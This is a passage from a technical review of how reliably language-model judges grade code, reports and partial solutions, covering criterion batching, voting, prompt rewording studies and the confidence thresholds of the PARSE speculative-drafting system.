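Checking several criteria in one call means a judge doesn't have to reread a long record for each one, but judges did much worse this way on coding records. With four criteria in a call, Kimi K2.6 lost 31.3 points compared with one criterion at a time, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 26.0 and Seed 2.0 Pro lost 15.7. On research reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

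The individual coding figures are erratic. With three criteria per call, gpt-oss-120b gained 6.6 points, but it lost 9.5 with two and 15.4 with four. GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five criteria, which would take it from about 81 to about 45, worse than chance. Small samples probably exaggerate some of these numbers, but every judge lost points with four or five criteria. The evidence a judge needs is scattered across tool calls, edits and repairs, and each extra criterion requires another search. A short function would be easier to search, so the losses may not occur there, especially if the judge gives a single verdict, as PARSE's does.

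Repeated votes helped a little on coding. Taking the majority of five runs changed scores by between −0.1 and +4.3 points, and more votes rarely added much. For gpt-oss-120b, the majority of nine runs scored 3.6 points lower than a single run. Most of its nine runs were wrong on 19.8% of the criteria. On those criteria, a single run was right 10.5% of the time, but the majority was always wrong. As with the olympiad proofs, voting made the judge's usual verdict more common, so if a judge habitually invents a requirement, voting would make false rejections more likely.

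### What "Correct by default" would change

The weak judges of olympiad proofs in the earlier tests accepted nearly everything, but the five judges of short programs reject too many correct ones. This gives some support to PARSE's lenient default for code. Under the shortest prompt, GPT-4o made 43 false rejections and 4 false acceptances on HumanEval. Under the bell-curve model, a neutral threshold would give about 16 of each, which would reduce total errors from 47 to about 32 but add about 12 false acceptances.

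Leniency would help Llama 3.1 8B much less, because its d′ is so low that even at a neutral threshold it would misjudge about 35% of the correct programs and 35% of the buggy ones. With the shortest prompt, Mistral Small 3.1 accepted 40% of the buggy QuixBugs programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones, so it had no bias towards rejection to correct there. The weaker judges on RuVerBench scored higher when told to fail doubtful work, so defaulting to "Correct" would probably have lowered their scores.

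A default also helps only when the judge is unsure. It should keep the judge from rejecting correct code that is unfamiliar or hard to follow, but not code in which the judge confidently reports a bug that isn't there. The faulty code it lets through will tend to have bugs that are hard to confirm by reading, such as a wrong result on an unusual input. This is a drawback in programming, because such bugs are common and a test would often expose them.

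None of these experiments uses the instruction "Correct unless there is a definite bug". RuVerBench's flexible prompt is about equivalent wording, so it isn't the opposite of the strict one.

### Tests on unfinished code

The judges in all these experiments saw finished functions, finished reports or whole agent runs. Direct tests of a written rubric on partial code are very hard to find. Yao and colleagues report how many of PARSE's finished programs pass their tests, which doesn't show how often the judge judged a prefix correctly.

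*FunPRM* (2026), which trains a scorer for partial programs, explains some of what makes partial code hard to score. Code has no obvious steps, and treating every line as one can produce hundreds, so FunPRM has the model write its program as a set of functions and treats each function as a step. Reliable labels are also hard to get, because tests can show whether a finished program works but not whether its first ten lines are sound. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) looked for published scorers that could guide a model while it writes code. Most of those with downloadable weights score only finished programs. It identifies two that score steps, but neither met its requirements, so it used a mathematics scorer on Python instead.

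Some material for a direct test already exists. The 2026 study made some of its buggy MBPP programs by joining a faulty opening to the rest of the correct solution. A researcher could show judges only the faulty openings and equally long openings of the correct programs, then count how often the judges miss a fault and how often they report one in correct code.

Even with such a set, the right label isn't always clear. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, point out that whether a claim about a code fragment is true depends on what one assumes about the missing code. They test such claims by looking for a plausible completion that makes them true. For example, the function for the largest number opens by taking the first item in the list. It is plausible that another part of the program rules out empty lists, so the code works, but it is also plausible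 that nothing does and the program can crash. The fragment "could still be extended to a correct solution", as PARSE's code mode puts it, but a warning about a crash is also reasonable.

The nearest evidence comes from coding agents. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in agent runs, including 600 from software engineering. The best of six judges identified the marked step in only 26.8% of the failed software runs. Every judge either flagged too many sound runs or missed too many failures. But software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake, often because a failing test alerted them. A judge that stops at the first mistake would therefore reject many partial runs that the agent could have rescued.

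Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this chance of rescue directly. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent from many points in each, and counted how often it then succeeded. They also asked four judges to name the first mistake in each run. The measured chance of success didn't fall at 64 of the 95 different steps the judges named. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, the difference between the two estimates can have a standard error of about 0.18, so the experiment probably missed some small losses. A step can also be a real mistake without lowering the chance of success if the task was already lost.

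The newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while GPT-5.5 flagged 4 and the older o3 flagged 3. Some of those runs may contain real mistakes that the agent overcame, but a human marker flagged only one of the 10, and Claude Opus 5.5, reading the same pages as the human, flagged none. Newer models can therefore also judge code too strictly.

These judges also read whole runs, including everything the agent did after the supposed mistake. *SWE-Trail* (2026) comes closer to grading a prefix. It compares a successful and an unsuccessful run on the same programming issue and finds where they diverge. A model then audits each run using only what came before that point, without seeing the later actions, the outcome or the correct patch. The comparison found such a point in 44 cases.

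## Experiments that reword the instructions and keep their meaning

PARSE's mathematics mode tells the judge to answer "Correct" unless it can point to a concrete error. Telling it to answer "Incorrect" only after finding a specific mistake would mean the same thing, so the judge should give the same verdicts under both instructions. Wording stability is how often a judge's verdict stays the same after such a rewording. Comparing verdicts under the strict and flexible prompts in earlier sections can't measure wording stability, because those prompts changed the standard.

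### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Judges sometimes disagree with themselves on an identical prompt, so some verdicts would change even if nobody touched the wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, give each item to a judge four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. JSS_para is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings. JSS_rep is the share that get the same verdict when the instruction stays the same. The effect of wording is

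ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep.

Suppose a judge gives the same judgment on 95% of items when the prompt is reworded and on 99% when it is repeated unchanged. Then ΔJSS = 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04, so rewording lowers agreement by 4 percentage points. The remaining 1 point of disagreement is due to chance.

A noisy judge can get the same −0.04 when rewording has a much larger effect. Let p be the probability that it answers "Correct" under one wording and q the probability under the other. Two independent runs with the first wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and one run with each wording agrees with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting the average repeat agreement for the two wordings from the agreement across wordings gives −(p − q)². If rewording lowers the chance of "Correct" from 60% to 40% on every item, agreement is 48% across wordings and 52% on repetition, so the difference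 is again −0.04. A judge with no randomness that changed its verdict on 20% of items would get −0.20.

This happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries. Through a direct connection, its ratings matched on 79% of items when the instructions were reworded and on nearly 100% when they were repeated unchanged. Inside an agent program that sent the items in batches of fifty, those figures fell to 56% and 68%. The gap between them, which measures the loss from rewording, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the ratings had become less consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret any result with repeat agreement below 90%.

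The formula also shows that ΔJSS can't be positive except by chance, so a loss is unsurprising and the important result is its size. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat losses below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, though they chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

### What JudgeSense found

The September 2026 version of JudgeSense has 880 items and tests 25 judges from eight developers.

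| Task | Items | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | 250 | Yes, no | 0.057 | Yes |
| How coherent is this summary? | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Which response is better? | 130 | A, B | 0.045 | No |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 250 | A, B | 0.034 | No |

The rewordings are modest. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" becomes "Is the following statement accurate?"

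The last column accounts for judges that come from the same company. Seven of the 25 are from Alibaba and probably share training data and methods, so similar results from them may be much weaker evidence than seven independent results. If all the judges are treated as independent, all four losses are clearly above 0.02. Grouping the judges by company makes the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and only the losses on factuality and coherence remain clearly above 0.02, though the other two are still distinguishable from zero.

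Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ratings to switch between. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Marks out of 7 or 10 for partial solutions may also be less stable than one-word verdicts, although most changes in coherence ratings were by a single point. One-word verdicts can hide instability, because a judge still answers "Correct" when its confidence in that answer drops from 95% to 60%.

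Judges differed widely. On factuality, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.016, Magistral Small lost 0.140, and Qwen3-8B, the judge in several of the mathematics experiments above, lost 0.060. Larger Qwen3 models weren't consistently more stable than smaller ones. The study includes no OpenAI models.

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version after reviewers found serious faults:

- They had written its 75 items directly into the program but described them as coming from existing benchmarks.
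- The right answer always came first in the two comparison tasks, so a judge that always chose A looked perfect.
- One factuality prompt reversed the question by asking whether the text contained errors. A judge that correctly answered "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other counted as inconsistent.

The reversed question produced nearly the same rate of disagreement in every judge, which suggested that the test was at fault. In the earlier version, the researchers had also concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge, based on three judges from one company. With 25 judges, the two matter about equally, and they have dropped the claim.

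The new version still relies on the assumption that rewording the instructions doesn't change their meaning. A program checks that both prompts in a pair allow the same answers and don't reverse the question, but nobody independently checked whether the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgment.

### Freer rewordings and a smaller study

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects. Five models judged dialogue, summaries and answers to questions, each under five wordings of the prompt. Kappa agreement was 0.89 when the researchers repeated a prompt. Across different wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, though the text gives 0.24. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

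Kappa makes the drop look larger than raw agreement would. Suppose a judge answers "Correct" 90% of the time under each of two wordings, and the verdicts agree on 90% of items. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Most early prefixes are sound, so judges grading them could easily have high raw agreement and a low kappa.

Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning. One prompt has the judge decide whether a response is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense proof can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. Annotators rated how closely the prompts in each pair matched in the task they set, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

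On three datasets with human ratings, the best wording raised the judge's correlation with those ratings by at most 0.02 over the original wording. Many individual verdicts can therefore change while a judge's average quality stays about the same, and choosing the wording with the best average score won't make the verdicts stable.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a smaller study, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two finished answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question. Some of this variation may be due to the order of the answers, which changed at random between runs. With the temperature set to zero, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

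Yagubyan then tested a second prompt on ten questions, one from each category, including mathematics and coding. Each judge compared the answers 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%). Chance probably explains only about one of these changes, since in the main experiment the majority verdict from 20 runs matched the majority verdict from all 50 about 97% of the time. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the rewording may not explain the other changes. The 25% is also a very rough estimate, because it comes from only ten questions.

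### Finding the unstable verdicts

Averages don't show which verdicts to distrust. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (October 2026) tries to estimate this for each item. Five judges compared 619 pairs of answers under the standard, strict and evidence-first rubrics described earlier, with the answers in both orders, for a total of 30 judgments per pair. The strict rubric changes the grading criterion, because it says that any answer with a material error should lose. Only the evidence-first rubric comes close to a rewording, but it adds a checking step.

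The study models the log-odds that judge j prefers the first answer in pair i under condition c as

a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + random error.

Here q_i is the preference the judges share for that answer, a_j is how strongly judge j responds to that preference, and b_j is the judge's general lean. Changing the rubric or order shifts all judges by δ_c and judge j by a further κ_jc. These shifts are the same for every pair of answers, but they change the probability most when the preference is close to even. A shift of 0.5 raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises one of 95% only to 97%.

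A risk score combines the predicted sensitivity to these changes, the uncertainty of the judges' shared preference, and how well each judge's confidence fits the rest of the panel. On the 419 pairs from the LLMBar test set, the majority verdict was wrong 37.1% of the time overall and 23.8% of the time in the half with the lowest risk scores. On the other 200 pairs, from LLMEval², the error rate was 21.0% overall and 16.0% in the lowest-risk half. The score can therefore help decide which verdicts a person should check.

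The study provides less evidence about wording. The sensitivity is the model's prediction for an item, not a record of whether the item's verdict changed, and it combines the rubric changes with the order changes. The study does not report a separate rate of changed verdicts for each rubric.

### Judges that ignore the rubric

A judge whose verdicts never change when its rubric is reworded may be ignoring the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B for this on 1,000 medical conversations with answers written by Gemma and by LLaMA. Another model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. The judge should then have reversed its verdict.

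It did so in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's. In most other cases (82.4% of all cases for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA), it marked the answer as meeting neither the criterion nor its opposite.

Some of those double rejections could be correct. If "gives the correct dose" becomes "gives an incorrect dose", an answer that mentions no dose meets neither criterion. Unfinished work would make this problem worse, since a solution that stops before the total states neither the right total nor a wrong one. The reversed criterion has to be "does not give the correct dose" for exactly one of the two to apply. The study also has no repeat baseline, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

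Another experiment in the paper kept the criterion and changed the answer. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to break it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded both answers correctly for 37.7% of the criteria and both incorrectly for 17.8%. For the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict. This is a poor result, even if some of the answers didn't meet or break the criterion as intended. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, so stronger judges would probably do better.

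Even stronger judges sometimes follow their own habits instead of the rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes a judge that rewarded an answer for being in English, the language of the request, instead of applying the criterion as written. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that the numbering of a scale also influences judges. It reversed the numbering but kept the description of each level, then converted the scores back. The change affected every judge to some extent. Grading partial solutions by marks lost instead of marks earned could cause a similar problem.

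### Testing for both failures

A rubric is useful only if its meaning determines the verdicts. A reliable judge must therefore respond to changes in the rubric's meaning but not its phrasing. A judge can easily pass a test of only one of these requirements by accident.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether those actions were safe under a written policy. The researchers reworded the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people checked that the new versions kept the same scope, exceptions, default verdict and other features. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

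| Judge | Verdicts changed on repetition | Extra changes after rewording (percentage points) | Verdicts changed from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Most of the changes in GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts were due to chance, so without the repeat baseline it would have looked very sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five models, showed no changes beyond the baseline. When the policy went from strict to lenient, all but one of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

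Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react about as strongly to rewording as to changes in meaning. That seems too harsh, because the lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, while no type of rewording changed more than about 10% beyond chance. For three of the judges, though, moving the exceptions to the front changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. That effect matters for PARSE, whose rubric consists largely of allowances and exceptions.

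To show that a judge understands the policy, a test should also include work whose correct verdict stays the same when the policy changes. A test that scores only the direction of the changes would give a perfect score to a judge that called everything unsafe under the strict policy and everything safe under the lenient one.

The custodian problem can supply such a test for partial solutions. The researcher starts with a rule that accepts unfinished work without errors, then rewords it, and finally replaces it with a rule that also requires a final answer. The right verdicts are:

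| Work | Original rule | Reworded rule | Final answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two lines of the solution | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| Complete solution ending in 50% | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Draft ending in 250% | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

A judge that ignores the rubric will still accept the first two lines of a solution when the rubric requires a final answer. A judge that becomes stricter overall when a requirement is added may also reject the complete solution. To separate the effect of wording from chance, researchers should run every version at least twice, on many problems and with several rewordings.

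The results should include the share of individual verdicts that changed. *PReMISE* (2026) measures stability by whether reworded rubrics rank the work in the same order. Comparing rankings is useful for choosing the best of several solutions, but it would not detect a rewording that lowered every mark by one point and pushed some solutions below the pass mark.

### How far the results apply to partial solutions

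None of these experiments uses partial solutions in mathematics, science or code, and tests of rewording that do are very hard to find. Weng and colleagues say their test doesn't measure step-by-step judging. Zhou and colleagues judge mathematical steps, but they vary how strict the judge is, not how a fixed standard is worded. The closest evidence comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who changed a few words and saw a small shift in F1, but that shift doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed.

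The same method can be used on rubrics for partial work. Rewording them would very likely affect the grades, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Among JudgeSense's tasks, the yes-or-no question about facts is the closest to a "Correct" or "Incorrect" verdict, but its instructions are only a sentence or two long. PARSE's rubric has many more clauses that someone could rephrase or move, which could make the effect larger. The effect may be smaller for concrete criteria such as arithmetic errors, since Subasic and colleagues found that judgments of factual correctness were more stable than judgments of whether a dialogue was interesting.

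Doubtful cases are probably the most sensitive to rewording, so the default verdict is a good clause to reword first. "Correct unless there is a definite error" and "Incorrect only if an error is certain" should mean the same, but one begins with "Correct" and the other with "Incorrect". In the safety experiments, putting the conditions for "safe" before those for "unsafe" made three judges more likely to answer "safe", though this reordering can also change which verdict the policy favors in borderline cases.

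PARSE's way of reading verdicts would make it easier to test the effect of rewording, since repeated runs should nearly always agree and the probabilities would also show changes in confidence that are too small to change the verdict. Judges that write a critique first vary more between runs, so they would need more repetitions, and this variation could hide part of the effect.

A test on partial solutions should also report agreement separately for sound and faulty prefixes. If 90 of 100 prefixes are sound and a rewording changes four verdicts, overall agreement is 96%. But if all four changes are on faulty prefixes, the rewording has changed 40% of the verdicts in that group.

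## What happens when a system acts on the verdicts

PARSE's verdicts determine how much of a small model's draft reaches the user. When a draft fails, a large model continues from the last accepted prefix. The draft can be cut at 40-token intervals. If the large model accepts no prefix, it answers the question from scratch. The main tests use Qwen3-8B as the small model and Qwen3-235B as the large one.

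PARSE saves time by judging several prefixes of a draft in a single pass. A language model writes one token at a time but can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. It gives a verdict only after a marker that opens its turn to reply, so PARSE adds a copy of this marker for each prefix and hides the text after that prefix from the copy. A 1,000-token draft gets 25 independent verdicts this way.

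Yao and colleagues define the last accepted point as the longest accepted prefix in the main text, but as the last prefix before the first rejection in Appendix A. Suppose the verdicts on six prefixes are Correct, Correct, Incorrect, Correct, Incorrect, Incorrect. The main text's rule keeps the fourth prefix, which is 160 tokens long, and the appendix's rule keeps the second, which is 80. If the third verdict was wrong, the main text's rule keeps 80 good tokens that the appendix's rule discards, but if it was right, the main text's rule keeps an error.

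The two descriptions also differ when every prefix passes but the complete draft fails, which can happen because the two prompts have different rules. In the main text, the large model then starts again. In the appendix's algorithm, it may continue from the end of the draft, after a final answer that the judge has just rejected. The appendix is probably the better guide to the results, since Yao and colleagues describe it as the procedure they ran.

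### Confidence and its thresholds

Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a log-score, or logit. PARSE's two-way confidence depends only on the gap between the logits for "Correct" (ℓ_C) and "Incorrect" (ℓ_I):

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_C − ℓ_I)).

Equal logits give a confidence of 50%. To reach a confidence of c, the gap must be ln(c / (1 − c)). The thresholds differ by decision and by judge:

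| Decision | Qwen3-235B: threshold | Gap needed | GLM-4.7: threshold | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the complete draft outright | 0.998 | 6.2 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Count a prefix as correct | 0.985 | 4.2 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| Accept the complete draft on a second look | 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Lowest prefix confidence allowed on that second look | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.83 | 1.6 |

The second check can accept drafts that narrowly miss the first threshold. With Qwen3-235B as judge, a draft that scores 0.96 still goes to the user if none of its prefixes scores below 0.90.

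Thresholds this high can override the rubric. Suppose the judge finds no error in a prefix but isn't sure that it is sound. The rubric says to answer "Correct" then, and the judge's two-way confidence is 95%. The program requires 98.5%, so it counts the prefix as incorrect. It would accept the prefix only if the rubric's default verdict raised the odds of "Correct" to about 66 to 1. By the earlier rule, this threshold makes sense if a false acceptance is about 66 times as harmful as a false rejection and the judge's confidence is a true probability of being right.

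The same problem may explain why the code prompt uses such a strong instruction to answer "Correct". A milder instruction might produce that verdict but leave the confidence below 0.998.

Yao and colleagues had to refit the thresholds when they used GLM-4.7 as the judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the small model. GLM-4.7's two logits are closer together, even for a correct draft. A sound prefix with a gap of 2.5 has a confidence of 92%, which passes at 0.88 but fails at 0.985. Nearly every draft would have failed with the old thresholds.

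They chose the new thresholds on a small calibration set so that the judge accepted the same share of drafts as before. This keeps the program fast but doesn't keep the error rates the same. If the new small model is right more often than the old one, the judge rejects more good drafts. If it is right less often, the judge accepts more wrong ones. With known answers for the calibration set, they could have held the false acceptance rate constant instead.

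How well a confidence threshold works also depends on how the program measures confidence. Ye and colleagues found that variation among critiques was a somewhat useful sign of error. But when the judge estimated the probability that its verdict was true, it ranked a wrong verdict as more uncertain than a right one only 33% of the time, which is worse than chance. They did not test a one-word reading like PARSE's.

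### What strict thresholds cost

The judge's plain verdict caught only about 65% of the wrong multiple-choice drafts, while a threshold of 0.997 caught nearly all of them. Yao and colleagues say the higher threshold wastes few good drafts, because precision and overall accuracy both stay flat as the threshold rises.

Flat precision implies the opposite. If the same share of rejections is deserved, catching more errors means raising more false alarms. Take 1,000 drafts, of which 400 are wrong, and suppose the plain verdict catches 260 of these with a precision of 80%. It then rejects 325 drafts, including 65 good ones. If a higher threshold catches all 400 errors, the result could look like any of these:

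| | Errors caught | Good drafts rejected | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 260 | 65 | 80% | 79.5% |
| High threshold, no new false alarms | 400 | 65 | 86% | 93.5% |
| High threshold, flat precision | 400 | 100 | 80% | 90% |
| High threshold, flat accuracy | 400 | 205 | 66% | 79.5% |

If precision stays the same as the judge catches more errors, it also rejects 35 more good drafts. If accuracy stays the same instead, it rejects 140 more. Both measures would rise if the judge rejected no more good drafts. Both can stay the same only if precision is 50%, in which case the judge rejects one more good draft for every extra error it catches.

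An experiment without the prefix checks also suggests that the large model rejected many good drafts. In this version, the large model either accepted the complete draft or started again. The small model writes about four times as fast, so drafting adds about a quarter to the large model's time, and the program has to accept about a quarter of the drafts to match the speed of the large model alone. It was slower on most test sets. Even allowing for the time spent judging, it probably accepted less than a third of the drafts on those sets, yet the small model was right more than half the time on six of the eight.

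With the prefix checks, PARSE was faster than the large model on all eight sets and about as accurate as the version without them. A false alarm about a complete draft matters much less when the large model can keep most of the text and rewrite only the end. This is a better argument for strict thresholds than flat precision is.

### Accuracy and speed

The table compares PARSE with each model working alone. The speed-up is in tokens per second relative to the large model.

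| Test set | Small model | Large model | PARSE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.6% | 86.8% | 82.8% | 1.46× |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.8% | 66.8% | 63.6% | 1.62× |
| GPQA | 36.4% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 1.25× |
| MATH | 76.4% | 70.8% | 75.6% | 2.24× |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 4.29× |
| MBPP+ | 66.9% | 79.9% | 74.6% | 1.70× |
| HumanEval+ | 70.7% | 83.5% | 87.2% | 1.62× |

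On MT-Bench, where another model scored the conversations from 1 to 10, the small model averaged 7.93, PARSE 8.88 and the large model 9.19.

The MATH result is weak evidence about the judge, because the small model did better than the large one. A judge that accepted every draft from the small model would have scored 76.4%, slightly more than PARSE. The small model's lead over the large one may be due to chance. The scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MATH and GSM8K are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 questions in each set. If so, the small model solved 191 of the MATH problems, the large one 177 and PARSE 189.

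Even where the large model is clearly better, a system can score between the two models without its judge recognizing the good drafts. A program with no judge that gave a random 32% of the MMLU-Pro questions to the small model and the rest to the large one would have an expected accuracy of 0.32 × 56.8 + 0.68 × 66.8 = 63.6%, the same as PARSE's. If all answers were equally long, it would run about 1.3 times as fast as the large model. PARSE ran 1.62 times as fast, so the judging helped there.

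The benefit is harder to see on the other two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and GPQA. On MMLU, PARSE reached 1.46 times the large model's speed, while random assignment could match PARSE's accuracy at about 1.5 times. On GPQA, PARSE reached 1.25 times, while random assignment could match its accuracy at about 1.4 times. The estimates for random assignment are rough, since PARSE probably trailed the large model by only ten questions on MMLU and seven on GPQA.

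With GLM-4.7 as the judge, PARSE's accuracy was within 1.6 points of the large model's on every set except MBPP+, where it lost 4.2 points. The speed-up was smaller, at 1.12 to 2.53 times on seven of the eight sets. On GPQA, PARSE ran at 0.95 times the speed of GLM-4.7 alone, because the two models disagreed so often that checking the drafts took more time than it saved.

### Errors behind a right answer

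In the earlier agricultural-exports example, PARSE reached the right answer after keeping a false sentence, so it would pass a test that checks only the chosen letter. By a rough count, the false sentence ends before token 80 and the kept text ends at about token 120. The prefixes at tokens 80 and 120 both contain the false sentence, so under the appendix's rule the judge must have accepted it twice, each time with at least 98.5% confidence.

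Many errors don't affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in long reasoning traces depend on one another, found that only 14.4% of erroneous steps led to a wrong answer. In 79.6% of cases the answer didn't depend on the error, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. The other 6.0% contributed to answers that were still correct. If a judge missed 100 such errors, then, only about 14 would lead to wrong answers. Errors probably lead to wrong answers more often in PARSE's drafts, because these are ordinary worked answers with little backtracking.

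Xie and colleagues found a similar gap in shorter solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions that reached the right answer, an LLM judge marked 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2%) as wrong.

### Judging one segment at a time

*SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which a small model writes one step at a time, and a large model scores each step's usefulness from 0 to 9 before the small model writes the next. If the score is 7 or higher, the step stays. Otherwise the large model rewrites it, and the small model continues from the rewritten step. Since the score is a single token, a check takes about as long as writing one or two tokens.

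SpecReason can return to the small model after a correction, which PARSE can't. If the only error is in chunk 3 of 25, SpecReason has the large model rewrite that one chunk, while PARSE has it write all 23 chunks from chunk 3 onward. But SpecReason has to stop 25 times for a verdict, and PARSE gets all its verdicts at once.

Pan and colleagues also varied the threshold, using QwQ-32B as the large model and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as the small one. AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition.

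| Questions | Accuracy, threshold 3 → 7 | Seconds per question, threshold 3 → 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.4% → 63.7% | 35.7 → 69.2 |
| AIME | 22.3% → 39.3% | 109.4 → 261.9 |
| GPQA | 33.1% → 50.7% | 72.7 → 223.0 |

The stricter threshold raised the score on MATH by only 4 points and took about twice as long. On AIME and GPQA, where the small model is much weaker than the large one, it raised scores by about 17 points and took two to three times as long.

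As with PARSE, the threshold doesn't carry over from one judge to another. Skywork-OR1, which is slightly worse at following instructions, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 both needed a higher threshold to avoid losing accuracy. With DeepSeek-R1, the small model's share of the steps fell from 40.8% to 23.2%.

SpecReason was also 0.4 to 9.0 points more accurate than the large model alone, but better judging may explain little of this gain. All answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, and the small models tend to use fewer tokens to reach an answer. On AIME, with one pair of models, SpecReason's lead shrank from 16.2 points to 4.7 when the limit rose from 4,096 tokens to 8,192.

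A comparison with Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, gives more direct evidence about the judge, QwQ-32B. Its average score rose with Math-Shepherd's, and their agreement was strongest on poor steps. These are averages, so the two models could still disagree about many individual steps, and Math-Shepherd itself makes mistakes.

Yao and colleagues found that PARSE was about as accurate as an adapted version of SpecReason and much faster. The adaptation may have put SpecReason at a disadvantage. It cut the text every 40 tokens instead of at the end of a step. It also used scores from 1 to 10, but the printed algorithm reads only the first digit, so it would have read any 10 as a 1 and rejected a top-scoring segment. The comparison also used a single threshold, although a different one could have made SpecReason faster or more accurate. *ConfSpec* (2026), which describes another program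 of this type, includes SpecReason at thresholds of 7 and 9.

*Arbitrage* (2025) points out another weakness of a fixed threshold. A low score means the small model's step is poor, but rewriting it helps only if the large model would do better. When a step is hard for both models, the program spends compute on a rewrite and gains little. *Arbitrage* argues for calling the large model only when it is likely to improve the step.

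### Finer scores

When a judge answers with a whole number, two solutions often get the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead computes an expected score from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score. If the judge gives one solution a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, the expected score is 4.6. If the probabilities for another solution are 90% and 10%, its expected score is 4.9. An ordinary judge would give both a 5. When the only labels are "Correct", worth 1, and "Incorrect", worth 0, the expected score is PARSE's two-way confidence.

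In a test on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed runs. Ordinary scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons, while expected scores never did. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of score levels increased to 20. Averaging over three separate criteria gave 78.3% accuracy, two to three points higher than any one criterion alone.

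For one pair of runs, Kwok and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times:

| Score | Right run ahead | Tie | Wrong run ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary score never put the wrong run ahead, because the two runs almost always tied. If a coin flip settled the ties, the ordinary score would pick the right run about 56 times, so the finer scores are better for a program that must choose one. A program that can send ties to a stronger judge might do better with the ordinary score.

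Using the judge to choose among five runs raised GPT-5.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%, so the judge achieved 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, it achieved 25% of the possible gain.

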